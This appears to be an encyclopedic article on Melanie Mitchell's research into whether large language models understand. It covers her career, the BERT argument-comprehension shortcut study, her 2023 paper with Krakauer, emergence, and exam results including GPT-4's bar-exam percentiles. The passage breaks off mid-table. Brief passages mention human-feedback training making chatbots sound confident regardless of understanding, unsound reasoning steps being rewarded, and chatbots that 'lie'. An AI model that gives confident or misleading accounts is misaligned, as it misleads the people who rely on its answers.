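# Melanie Mitchell on whether large language models understand, 2022 to 2026

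## Melanie Mitchell and the question she asks about language models

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico. She studies how people and machines form abstractions and draw analogies. In much of her writing since 2022, she asks whether large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, understand what they write about as people do or reach good answers in some other way. She thinks that fluent prose and high test scores have not shown humanlike understanding, and that the usual tests are too weak to settle the question.

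### Career and earlier writing

Mitchell received her doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan in 1990. For it, she worked with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that made analogies between short strings of letters. One of their 1990 papers was titled "The emergence of understanding in a computer model of concepts and analogy-making", so she was using the word "understanding" about a computer program three decades before ChatGPT. The programmers wrote Copycat's concepts by hand, and anyone could read the code to see what the program had to work with. Nobody can yet fully see this for a large language model, which is one reason so much of her recent work consists of experiments on how models behave.

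On her website, Mitchell lists later posts at Michigan, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Oregon Graduate Institute and Portland State University, and a long association with the Santa Fe Institute. Through the 1990s and 2000s she published mostly on complex systems and genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by imitating natural selection), and her book *Complexity: A Guided Tour* won the Phi Beta Kappa Science Book Award in 2010. She has also long written about the public image of AI. The earliest item in her *Essays and Book Reviews* is a 1985 magazine article, "Artificial Intelligence and the Popular Press".

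Mitchell calls the underlying problem the "barrier of meaning", a phrase she took from the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota. As she recounts in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), Rota wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through it. Mitchell introduced the phrase to general readers in a November 2018 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which the journal *Information* republished in 2019. As evidence, she described mistakes that AI programs had made. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man". Google Translate used the French word for a writing pen when the pen in question held a pig. Vision programs misidentified other objects in a picture of a living room after researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner. Programs that played a game at a superhuman level failed when the background colour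 of the screen was changed. Mitchell concluded that such programs did not understand their inputs or outputs in any humanlike way, and she thought larger networks and more data were unlikely to change this.

The individual mistakes were made by 2018 software and are weak evidence about later systems. Her doubt about scale has held up only in part. The industry took the course she had advised against. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she reports that the models' language improved dramatically as the networks and their training texts grew, but she does not accept that the barrier has been overcome.

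Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, opens with a meeting in May 2014 at which Hofstadter confessed that progress in AI terrified him. According to Penguin's description, she asks how far "smart" machines can think or understand, and whether AI needs such qualities at all. The second question is a fair one to ask of everything she has written since, because a system that does its job reliably may not need to understand it. She has generally replied that this reliability is in doubt.

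### Writing since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and nearly all of Mitchell's work on language models dates from after that. The main items, with the dates and titles that Mitchell gives:

- *Quanta*, December 2022: "What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?", a year after her essay there on what it means for AI to understand.
- *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023: "The debate over understanding in AI's large language models", with David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, on what would count as understanding.
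- *Science*, seven columns in the "Expert Voices" series:
  - 13 July 2023: *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*
  - 10 November 2023: *AI's challenge of understanding the world*
  - 21 March 2024: "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"
  - 15 August 2024: "The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence"
  - 14 November 2024: "The metaphors of artificial intelligence"
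  - 20 March 2025: "Artificial intelligence learns to reason"
  - 24 July 2025: "Why AI chatbots lie to us"
- Substack: a newsletter that shares its title with the 2019 book. In its archive Mitchell has longer and more technical pieces than the columns allowed, among them "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?" (December 2024) and "LLMs and World Models" (two parts, February 2025).
- Experimental papers, 2023 to 2026: the ConceptARC puzzles (2023), two studies of analogy with Martha Lewis (2024 and 2025), and a comparison of models with children and adults, with Claire Stevenson as first author (2026).
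- *AI Magazine*, 2026: "Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models". The principles also formed the core of *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, her invited talk of 4 December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest yearly conferences on machine learning.
- *The Yale Review*, 8 June 2026: "Jagged Intelligence", on the unevenness of what these systems can do and why it makes forecasts about them unreliable.
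- NeurIPS 2026, two accepted papers, both with Claas Beger as first author: "PotARCin" and "Distinguishing performance from competence in evaluations of humanlike abstract reasoning".

The most recent of these is the work on grid puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), released in September, tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the same rule in other ways, such as repairing an example that breaks it. Its companion paper had no public preprint by early October. In August, Mitchell also discussed her views at length with the mathematician Steven Strogatz in the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Her own list has no magazine essay later than June.

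### How engineers train a language model

A neural network is a program, loosely inspired by the brain, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these weights. A large language model (LLM) is a very big neural network that works on text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

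In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes the first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Her example is the fragment "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A well-trained model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability, and "grapes" or "apocalypse" almost none. A separate program then compares these probabilities with the actual next word and uses a method called back-propagation to calculate which weights to change, and by how much, to make that word more probable.

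In the standard version, the penalty for each guess is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Say the text went on with "deserved". A model that had given this word a probability of 0.2 pays a penalty of about 1.61, and one that had given it 0.4 pays about 0.92. Training pushes the average penalty down over an enormous quantity of web pages, books and transcripts. (In practice the units are often pieces of words, called tokens, but the principle is the same.)

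The result can continue any text, but it is not yet a chatbot. Engineers train it further on conversations and on following instructions. They rely heavily on human feedback, in which workers pick the best of several replies to the same request. Engineers commonly train a second network to predict those choices, then adjust the language model toward replies that network scores highly. Companies use this stage to make the system friendly, have it refuse dangerous requests and get it to make things up less often. Mitchell concludes that ChatGPT is no longer simply a language model and is better described as a "highly complex software system". Because human feedback favours replies that people like, it trains the system to sound confident and helpful, so that manner is poor evidence that the system understands.

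A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Engineers typically give it problems whose answers a computer can check, in mathematics or programming, let it make many attempts, and reinforce whatever led to the correct answers. Writing the steps takes extra computing time, sometimes a great deal. In her newsletter post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell cites an estimate of close to $5,000 per puzzle for an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on one test. People disagree about whether these steps are reasoning. Training usually rewards the final answer, so plausible but unsound steps can be rewarded as much as sound ones. Quanta Magazine opened its August episode by asking whether such a system is reasoning or producing text that looks like reasoning.

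### What a right answer can mean

There is a serious argument that prediction on this scale requires understanding. In the earlier sentence about the professor, "he" is the student if the next word is "deserved" and the professor if it is "intended". Predicting the next word well in such sentences seems to require some understanding of grades, including who gives them and who resents them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly argued that a network that predicts text well enough must be learning about the world the text describes. Mitchell presents his argument in The Yale Review.

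But the penalty depends only on the probability of the right word, and a network can raise that probability in more than one way. It may have developed something like a grasp of the subject, been trained on the same question or a close copy, or learned a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answer.

An anecdote from Mitchell's column *AI's challenge of understanding the world* illustrates the difference, though it concerns a car and not a chatbot. A Tesla owner wrote on Twitter that his self-driving car kept stopping at one place for no reason he could find. Then he noticed a billboard there that showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign. A self-driving system could stop at every stop sign on a test route because it has some grasp of what stop signs are for, because it has a record of where the signs on that route are, or because it brakes for anything red and eight-sided. All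 three systems would get a perfect score on that route. But the one that relies on its record would fail to stop at a new sign on an unfamiliar road, and the one that relies on shape would brake for the billboard. Only a system with some grasp of stop signs should handle both.

In practice, a system can remember some answers, guess others from surface patterns and still generalise to some degree. A single failure on a new case proves little, since people misread things too. Useful evidence comes from giving many new cases to both the system and people.

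Most published results report a system's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Accuracy is the share of questions the system gets right. One benchmark that Mitchell mentions, GSM-8K, has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone why a system scored well. To find out, they have to test robustness, meaning whether performance holds up when they reword a problem or vary it in ways that should not matter. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* cites a warning from Mitchell's newsletter that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

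The distinction affects how far people can trust a system with cases that its makers never tried. It also matters for claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, though its definition is part of the dispute. Other researchers also find the measurements inadequate. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI and that this ambiguity feeds subjective claims. Ryan Burnell had worked with Mitchell on a 2023 article about how researchers report AI test results. Another co-author, Shane Legg, had forecast human-level AI by the mid-2020s, a prediction Mitchell singled out for doubt in her 2018 essay.

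Mitchell has made two claims of different strength. In 2018 she stated flatly that the programs of the day did not understand. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* she made a weaker claim about evidence, that the test results as of July 2023 made it hard to conclude that AI systems matched human intelligence or soon would. By June 2026, in The Yale Review, she was closer to the stronger claim again, writing that whatever inner models of the world these systems may have are unlike ours. Finding a benchmark's questions in a model's training text supports only the claim about evidence, because the model might have passed without having seen them. Supporting the stronger claim requires controlled tests in which people who can solve the original problems also solve the variants but the models do not, and those failures must persist as the models improve.

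## What understanding would be: the 2023 paper with David Krakauer

Testing whether a machine understands requires some idea of what understanding is, and Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) proposed one in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. Much of the five-page article, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports other people's views. The proposal fills only a few paragraphs, but other researchers still use it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field from July, begins its discussion of the debate with their account.

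### The two camps

According to Mitchell and Krakauer, AI researchers agreed until recently that their programs did not understand the data they processed. One of their examples is face-recognition software, which does not understand that faces are parts of bodies or what it means to "face" an unpleasant situation. The agreement ended with language models, and some researchers came to expect that a large enough network trained on enough text would reach human-level understanding.

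Those who credit the models with understanding point mainly to what the models can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, concluded from conversations with the company's LaMDA system that such programs "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that, on one account of human thought, a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other words and ideas, and that a network can learn many of those relations from text. Supporters also pointed to test scores. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, often equalled or beat people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, sets of language exercises in which a program must, for instance, decide whether one sentence follows from another.

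The other camp argues that a network trained only to predict words has learnt the form of language but has had no contact with the things that words are about. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle". People know what it means because they have bodies and have felt it, while a model can only connect the word with other words. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained until "the heat death of the universe". Others consider the models closer to libraries than to thinkers.

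Sceptics also use the Eliza effect to explain why the models impress people so much. The effect is the human tendency to attribute understanding and agency to a machine that shows even a hint of humanlike language or behaviour. Mitchell and Krakauer cite Hofstadter for the term, which comes from ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA often just turned a user's statements back into questions, but some people who talked to it believed that it understood them. The effect is a good reason to distrust the impression that a conversation leaves, but it cannot show that the impression is false, because people would also get it from a machine that did understand.

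To show how evenly the field was split, Mitchell and Krakauer cite a survey of natural-language processing researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Researchers were asked in May and June of that year whether some model trained only on text, "given enough data and computational resources", could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% agreed. Mitchell and Krakauer report this as 51% of 480 people, which is slightly inaccurate. Although 480 people completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Each percentage also leaves out anyone who declined to take a side.

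Nissani (2025), who argues in *Large Language Models Understanding* that the models do not understand, cites the survey figure as an approximate 50/50 split of opinion among researchers. The figure is weaker evidence of such a split than that suggests. The statement concerns what some model could do in principle, so a person could agree with it and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. The organisers also deliberately left "understand" undefined. And Americans, who agreed far more often than Europeans (61% against 31%), made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Weighting Americans by their share of the membership would lower agreement to roughly 45%, if the researchers who did not answer resemble those who did.

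Two other answers in the survey are more relevant to Mitchell's work. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images and other kinds of data. Only 36% thought text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. So some people who believed a model could learn to understand from text doubted that a written test would show it.

### The test that BERT nearly passed

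Mitchell and Krakauer's main evidence comes from a written test, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two further statements, and the system must choose the statement that fits the argument. In their sample item, the claim is that felons should be allowed to vote, and the reason is that a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. Statement A is "Grand theft auto is a felony" and statement B is "Grand theft auto is not a felony". A is right, because the car thief's case is relevant to felons only if car theft is a felony.

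A program would seem to need some grasp of the argument to see this. Ivan Habernal and colleagues introduced the test in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) and reported that a simple language model did no better than chance on it. They took this as a sign that no system could solve the task "by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did much better. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao trained it 20 times on the task's 1,210 training examples. The best run got 77% of the test items right, and the median run got 71.2%. Untrained people averaged 79.8%, and trained people 90.9%. When Mitchell and Krakauer write of "near-human performance", they are comparing BERT's best run with untrained people.

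Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the world knowledge the items required, so they looked for words that might hint at the right answer. They measured each word's coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of all items in which the word appears in only one of the two statements. Productivity is the share of those items in which that statement is the right one. Because each item has two statements, any word with a productivity above 50% helps a machine guess. The strongest single cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%.

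That cue alone would not have given BERT a high score. A system that chose the statement with "not" wherever it could, and guessed elsewhere, would score about 57% on the whole dataset (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). It would do barely better than chance on the test items, where the productivity of "not" was only 52%. In the felon item, the cue points to the wrong statement. BERT must have combined many weaker signals, and Niven and Kao found others, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot".

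To see how much such signals could explain together, Niven and Kao trained BERT on incomplete items. Given only the two statements, with no argument to follow, its best run still scored 71.2%. They then paired every item with a copy in which the claim was reversed and the answer switched. For example, one item claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it, and the right statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to Google. After this change, "not" and every other word in the statements appeared in right answers exactly as often as in wrong ones.

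| What BERT received | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete items | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| The two statements only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| The statements and the reason | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| The statements and the claim | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Complete items, test set with reversed copies | 53.3% | 50.5% |

Niven and Kao concluded that cues accounted for BERT's entire score. They argued this partly by adding up results from the best runs: 71 points from the statements alone, four more from adding the reason and two more from adding the claim, for a total of 77. This sum is weak evidence, since the median run did worse with either addition. BERT's fall to 50% on the reversed copies is much better evidence, because a system that followed the arguments should have handled both versions.

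This proves that a system can come within three points of untrained people on a comprehension test without understanding anything the test was about. It also shows that a test's designers can miss the cues in it. But the finding is about BERT after training on data in which the cues worked. In a footnote, Niven and Kao say that BERT beat chance when they also trained it on reversed items, and they attribute this to further word patterns. They give no scores for people on the reversed items, though a person who could do the originals should have little trouble with them.

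The experiment also did not involve GPT-3 or PaLM, the models that had started the argument. Mitchell and Krakauer extend its result to such models by inference. Researchers have found shortcuts in several standard tests, so there are probably others that nobody has noticed, and a network with hundreds of billions of parameters can pick up far subtler ones than BERT could. This is reasonable, but they also suggest that any test may contain enough correlations for such a network to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. Taken literally, this would discount every good result in advance, so no further written test could count as evidence against the suggestion.

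Niven and Kao recommended that researchers adopt the reversed dataset as the standard, but the original is still in use. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates models up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 46 argumentation tasks, cites Habernal's original dataset as its source for this task.

### Concepts as compact causal models

According to Mitchell and Krakauer, BERT lacked concepts. They admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. They describe concepts as mental models of categories, situations and events in the world, and of one's own inner states and self. Understanding comes from the relations among these concepts, which form hierarchies and include knowledge of what causes what. With these models, people can predict, generalise, draw analogies, combine ideas in new ways, reason about what would have happened otherwise, intervene in the world to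 test a hypothesis and explain what they understand to others.

The felon item is an example of this. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, the preprint of the article, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) list some of the knowledge a human reader brings to the item: that felonies are more serious than misdemeanours, that stealing a car can harm its owner, that 17-year-olds are not yet full adults, that governments grant the right to vote and that losing it can harm the felon. A reader who knows this can also handle the reversed claim, or a version about tax fraud, with no further training.

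Their other illustration is the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, circles whose centres travel along other circles. The predictions were good enough to use, but the system needed many adjustable parts and didn't explain what caused the motions. Kepler simplified it by replacing the circles with ellipses. Newton then derived the ellipses from gravity, and the same short law covers the Moon, comets and a falling stone. Mitchell and Krakauer think that human understanding, in individuals as in science, also moves toward small models with clear causes, and that it needs little data. A language model with billions of parameters, fitted to terabytes of text, looks more like Ptolemy's system than Newton's.

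Psychologists disagree about other aspects of concepts, including how far they are innate, how much they depend on having a body, and what part language and culture play in them. Mitchell and Krakauer list these disputes without taking sides. They rely only on the long-standing view that concepts, understood as causal mental models, are the units of human understanding. They judged that the language models of early 2023 lacked the abilities that go with such concepts, though the largest had shown "limited sparks" of these abilities.

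### Three questions and a plural answer

They did not conclude that language models cannot understand. They set out three possibilities as questions for research:

- Talk of understanding may be a category error. It would mistake links between words for links between words and physical, social or mental experience, and language models would never be the kind of thing that can understand.
- The models, or their near successors, may form something like human concepts even without physical experience, and form better ones as they grow.
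- The models may have no such concepts and still, through enormous systems of correlations, acquire abilities that are functionally equivalent to human understanding, or forms of logic that people cannot reach.

Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious", or the solutions "shortcuts", if the correlations did turn out to be functionally equivalent. They suggest that people should perhaps then speak of "a new, nonhuman form of understanding".

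Mitchell and Krakauer end the article by leaning, with plenty of hedging, toward that last idea. They cite two DeepMind systems, AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as cases in which correlation at great scale has produced something like an alien intuition. They write that AI has arguably created machines with "new modes of understanding", which they compare to new species in a zoo. Just as species suit different environments, they argue, problems that call for huge amounts of recorded knowledge will favour language models, and problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms will favour people. They say scientists should find out how each kind of understanding works and how to combine them. This is compatible with Mitchell's remark in The Yale Review three years later that whatever models of the world these systems have are unlike ours.

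The journal received the article on 12 October 2022 and accepted it in February 2023. ChatGPT was released in between, but it had little effect on the argument. The survey, the BERT example and the passage on modes of understanding are almost the same in the preprint and the published version. The middle of the article changed. In the preprint, Mitchell and Krakauer compared human understanding to developing scientific theories, and asked whether language models form compressed "theories". In the final version, they replaced theories with concepts. Concepts are easier to apply to everyday cases, since a child can have the concept of a tickle without a theory of it, and they are closer to Mitchell's own research.

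Mitchell and Krakauer also changed how they used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". In the preprint, it described a system whose correlations did everything that human understanding does. In the published version, they ask whether such a system might deserve a better description, which is slightly more favorable to the models. But they are more cautious about psychological tests. The preprint listed humanlike results on these tests among the optimists' evidence, and the published article also warns that tests reliable for people may not be reliable for machines.

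### Objections and replies

If a model's correlations supported every ability on Mitchell and Krakauer's list, in every case anyone could devise, it would be odd to keep calling them shortcuts. Niven and Kao could call the cues shortcuts because they had built cases in which the cues failed. Without such cases, the only remaining objection would be about what happens inside the system. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table. Many people would deny that it understands anything, and the account of concepts supports this view, since the table compresses nothing and represents no causes.

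No real system could store such a table, because there are too many possible conversations. A finite machine that kept answering new questions correctly must have found some regularity that makes its answers right. So the puzzle matters less in practice than it seems to. Researchers will either find cases where the pattern breaks, or their repeated failure to find any will become evidence that the model has more than a shortcut.

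Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) answered the preprint in *Large Language Models*, a paper for the language-technology conference EMNLP. They count the preprint's argument as a weaker form of the claim that such models only predict the next word, and they reply that a simple training objective does not limit what a network comes to represent. A model that continues "The capital city of the Netherlands is" with "Amsterdam" may have divided the phrase into its grammatical parts and learnt internal codes that relate the city to the country systematically, though nobody explicitly trained it to do either. Van Dijk and colleagues do not claim that this amounts to real understanding, which they think nobody can observe in another person or a machine. In their view, people attribute beliefs and wishes to one another because doing so is useful. If someone is running towards a bus stop,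 assuming that she wants to catch the bus lets us predict that she will wave to the driver. They ask when it is similarly useful to treat a language model as if it understood.

They complain that critics invoke "real" understanding without saying what it is, but the critics they name there do not include Mitchell and Krakauer, who had at least tried to say. Mitchell could also accept much of their practical test. Someone who says a colleague understands fractions expects her to solve the next problem however it is worded. Saying the same of a model is useful only if that expectation holds, and robustness tests measure whether it does.

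Disagreement remains over whether anything besides behaviour should count. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding by the answers and explanations a system gives to a chosen range of questions. Mitchell and Krakauer also want to know what mechanism produces the answers.

It is harder to say whether their account is fair to systems unlike us. Needing little data is a great advantage to an animal with a short life and a limited memory. It matters less to a machine that can read most of the web, and needing more data does not prove that the machine failed to understand what it read. People often fall short of the standard too. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that human thinking is uneven (an excellent logician may be a terrible composer), and that nobody infers from human errors that people cannot think. Mitchell and Krakauer partly avoid this objection by calling the understanding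 they describe "humanlike" and never saying that it is the only kind. But this also limits what a failed test can show, because, as they allow, a model may lack humanlike understanding and have some other kind.

*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) identifies a further confusion, between a definition of understanding that requires consciousness and one that does not. In philosophy, zombies are imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no inner experience. The tickle example depends on the definition that requires consciousness, because what the language model lacks is a sensation. The account of concepts mostly does not depend on that definition, since prediction, analogy and explanation do not obviously require a system to feel anything, and Mitchell and Krakauer leave room for concepts formed without physical experience. A reader persuaded by the tickle example may therefore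 be agreeing with a different argument from the one in the rest of the article.

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, do look at mechanisms in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), and they grant the models some understanding. They quote Mitchell and Krakauer's view that concepts are the fundamental units of human understanding, and argue that language models have something that does the same job. They rely on research that traces the calculations inside a network. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity that responds to varied descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it, and that reaches its highest levels only for that bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model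 answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influences what the model writes.

Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding. They add two more demanding kinds. In the first, a model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes in the world. In the second, it finds a compact principle behind many facts. To support the idea that training can produce such principles, they describe "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed to have only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly, typically while its internal complexity falls. This is a small version of the step from Ptolemy to Kepler, though researchers first observed it in small networks trained on simple, artificial problems.

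The evidence for concepts in Mitchell and Krakauer's full sense is weaker. The bridge pattern shows that a model can recognise one thing under many descriptions, but not that it knows what bridges are for or what would happen if a cable broke. Beckmann and Queloz themselves say that shallow rules of thumb operate beside the better mechanisms in the same model, and that this affects how far people can trust it. On their account, a model would understand some of what it writes and guess at the rest, and a user would have trouble telling which was which.

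### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

In 2023 Mitchell and Krakauer praised compact models but did not say how to recognise one inside a neural network. They partly addressed this in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), written with John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, for the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*.

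AI researchers usually call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large ones suddenly have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys around 100 papers, most of which use the word this way. In a typical example, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Some of these jumps become smooth improvements when researchers use a finer measure than right or wrong.

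For Krakauer and colleagues, a jump in a score is beside the point. In complexity science a property is emergent when scientists can describe a system in fewer, larger terms and ignore the small-scale detail. An engineer can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without following a single molecule. Krakauer and colleagues call this coarse-graining. They would speak of emergence when at least some of these conditions hold:

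- Scaling: adding more of the same parts produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state allows a new description.
- Compression: the system builds condensed internal representations and uses them to work better.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" in which it can encode regularities.
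- Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence as "the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems". In people, analogy often connects the problems. For example, the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, began as an idea about particular cases, and physicists extended it to gravity, electricity and sound. A pocket calculator has many efficient procedures and is far better than people at arithmetic, but it cannot detect a similarity between two of its procedures or adapt one to a new purpose. They call it capable but not intelligent. In their view, language models show emergent capability at best, and nobody has yet shown emergent intelligence in them.

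Krakauer and colleagues explain why high scores cannot settle whether a language model's abilities are emergent. The atoms in a quartz crystal follow simple rules, and nobody put the crystal's electrical properties into them. A language model, by contrast, takes in a vast amount of structure from human writing, and training adjusts each of its parts individually, so an impressive ability may simply come from the training text. To show emergence, researchers would have to find coarse-grained variables inside the network and show that they explain its behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues consider some candidates, including evidence of internal models of a board game, and judge them provocative but incomplete.

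This gives the 2023 article a practical test and narrows its conclusion. In 2023, a system that matched human abilities through correlations alone might have counted as having a new mode of understanding. Under the later definitions, it would be very capable, like a calculator, but not intelligent, because intelligence means doing "more with less". Krakauer and colleagues still expect brute-force methods to be extremely useful on some problems.

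The most disputable part of the definition is its emphasis on efficiency. Mitchell and Krakauer count low energy use as a mark of intelligence, while conceding that evolution never selected language models for efficiency. But a mathematician who needs ten years of work to prove a theorem does not understand it less than one who needs a week.

Their best example of how efficiently people learn comes from experiments in which monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols. Through long trial and error, both developed a particular organisation of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. People could also develop it within minutes, after someone explained the task to them in words. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in a language model. Models do regularly follow rules that first appear in a user's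 request, with no change to their weights, and the three mention a proposal that this skill accounts for many of the abilities that others call emergent. Researchers who can record a model's internal activity before and after a sentence of instruction could test whether the instruction reorganises that activity as it did in the hippocampus.

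## Exams written for people, and Mitchell's rules for testing machines

While Mitchell and Krakauer's article was awaiting publication, the public argument about understanding turned to exam results. Professors had begun giving ChatGPT their own students' exams. According to Semafor's *Here are all the academic exams ChatGPT has passed (and failed)*, a running list from January 2023, it answered about 60% of the questions correctly on most parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which is within the passing range. At the University of Minnesota Law School it earned a C+ over four final exams. BestColleges' *What Exams Has ChatGPT Passed?* lists its rank in each: 36th of 40 students in constitutional law, 18th of 19 in employee benefits, 66th of 67 in taxation and last of 75 in torts.

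Mitchell looked into the business exam. Christian Terwiesch, who teaches operations management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, pasted questions from his final exam into ChatGPT for *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (2023). He printed the answers, graded them himself and put the overall performance at B to B-.

Two of ChatGPT's answers got an A+. One question described a plant that turns iron ore into briquettes in seven steps and asked which step limits its output. The question was hard because it did not state the capacity of some steps. The second reactor holds 200 tons for four hours at a time, so it can process 50 tons an hour, less than any other step. ChatGPT identified this step and explained its answer well. The other question was about a firm that buys old paintings and sells them for four times what it paid. The firm expects to sell its whole stock 1.5 times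 a year and wants $3 million in annual revenue. The paintings it sells in a year will have cost it $750,000, so it needs a stock worth $500,000, as ChatGPT correctly answered.

In a Substack post of 9 February 2023, "Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?", Mitchell rewrote one of the A+ questions. She said on a podcast that March that she had kept the problem exactly the same and changed only the story around it (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 088*). ChatGPT did badly on the new version, and in her July column in *Science* she called its response incoherent.

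Such a rewrite is easy to make up. Suppose a shop buys lamps for $50 each, sells them for $200, sells its whole stock twice a year and wants $1 million in annual revenue. It needs $125,000 of stock, which takes the same two steps to work out as the answer to the painting question. If a student could answer the painting question but not this one, a teacher would wonder how the student got the first answer.

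### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many American states, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Three months earlier, in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), the law professors Michael Bommarito and Daniel Katz had found GPT-3.5 about 17% behind human test-takers on the multiple-choice part. They then worked with the legal technology company Casetext to test GPT-4. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) quotes the announcement of the result, which called it "a watershed moment".

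The bar exam has a maximum of 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 got 297 or 298, depending on the source. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, even Arizona's high pass mark was 273, so GPT-4 passed. The dispute is about whether its score was in the top 10%.

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of OpenAI's figure and found none in its documentation. A footnote in Katz and Bommarito's draft paper mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". The figure fits a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in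 February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and only 284 were taking it for the first time. GPT-4's percentile therefore depends heavily on who else is in the room:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
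| Those who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

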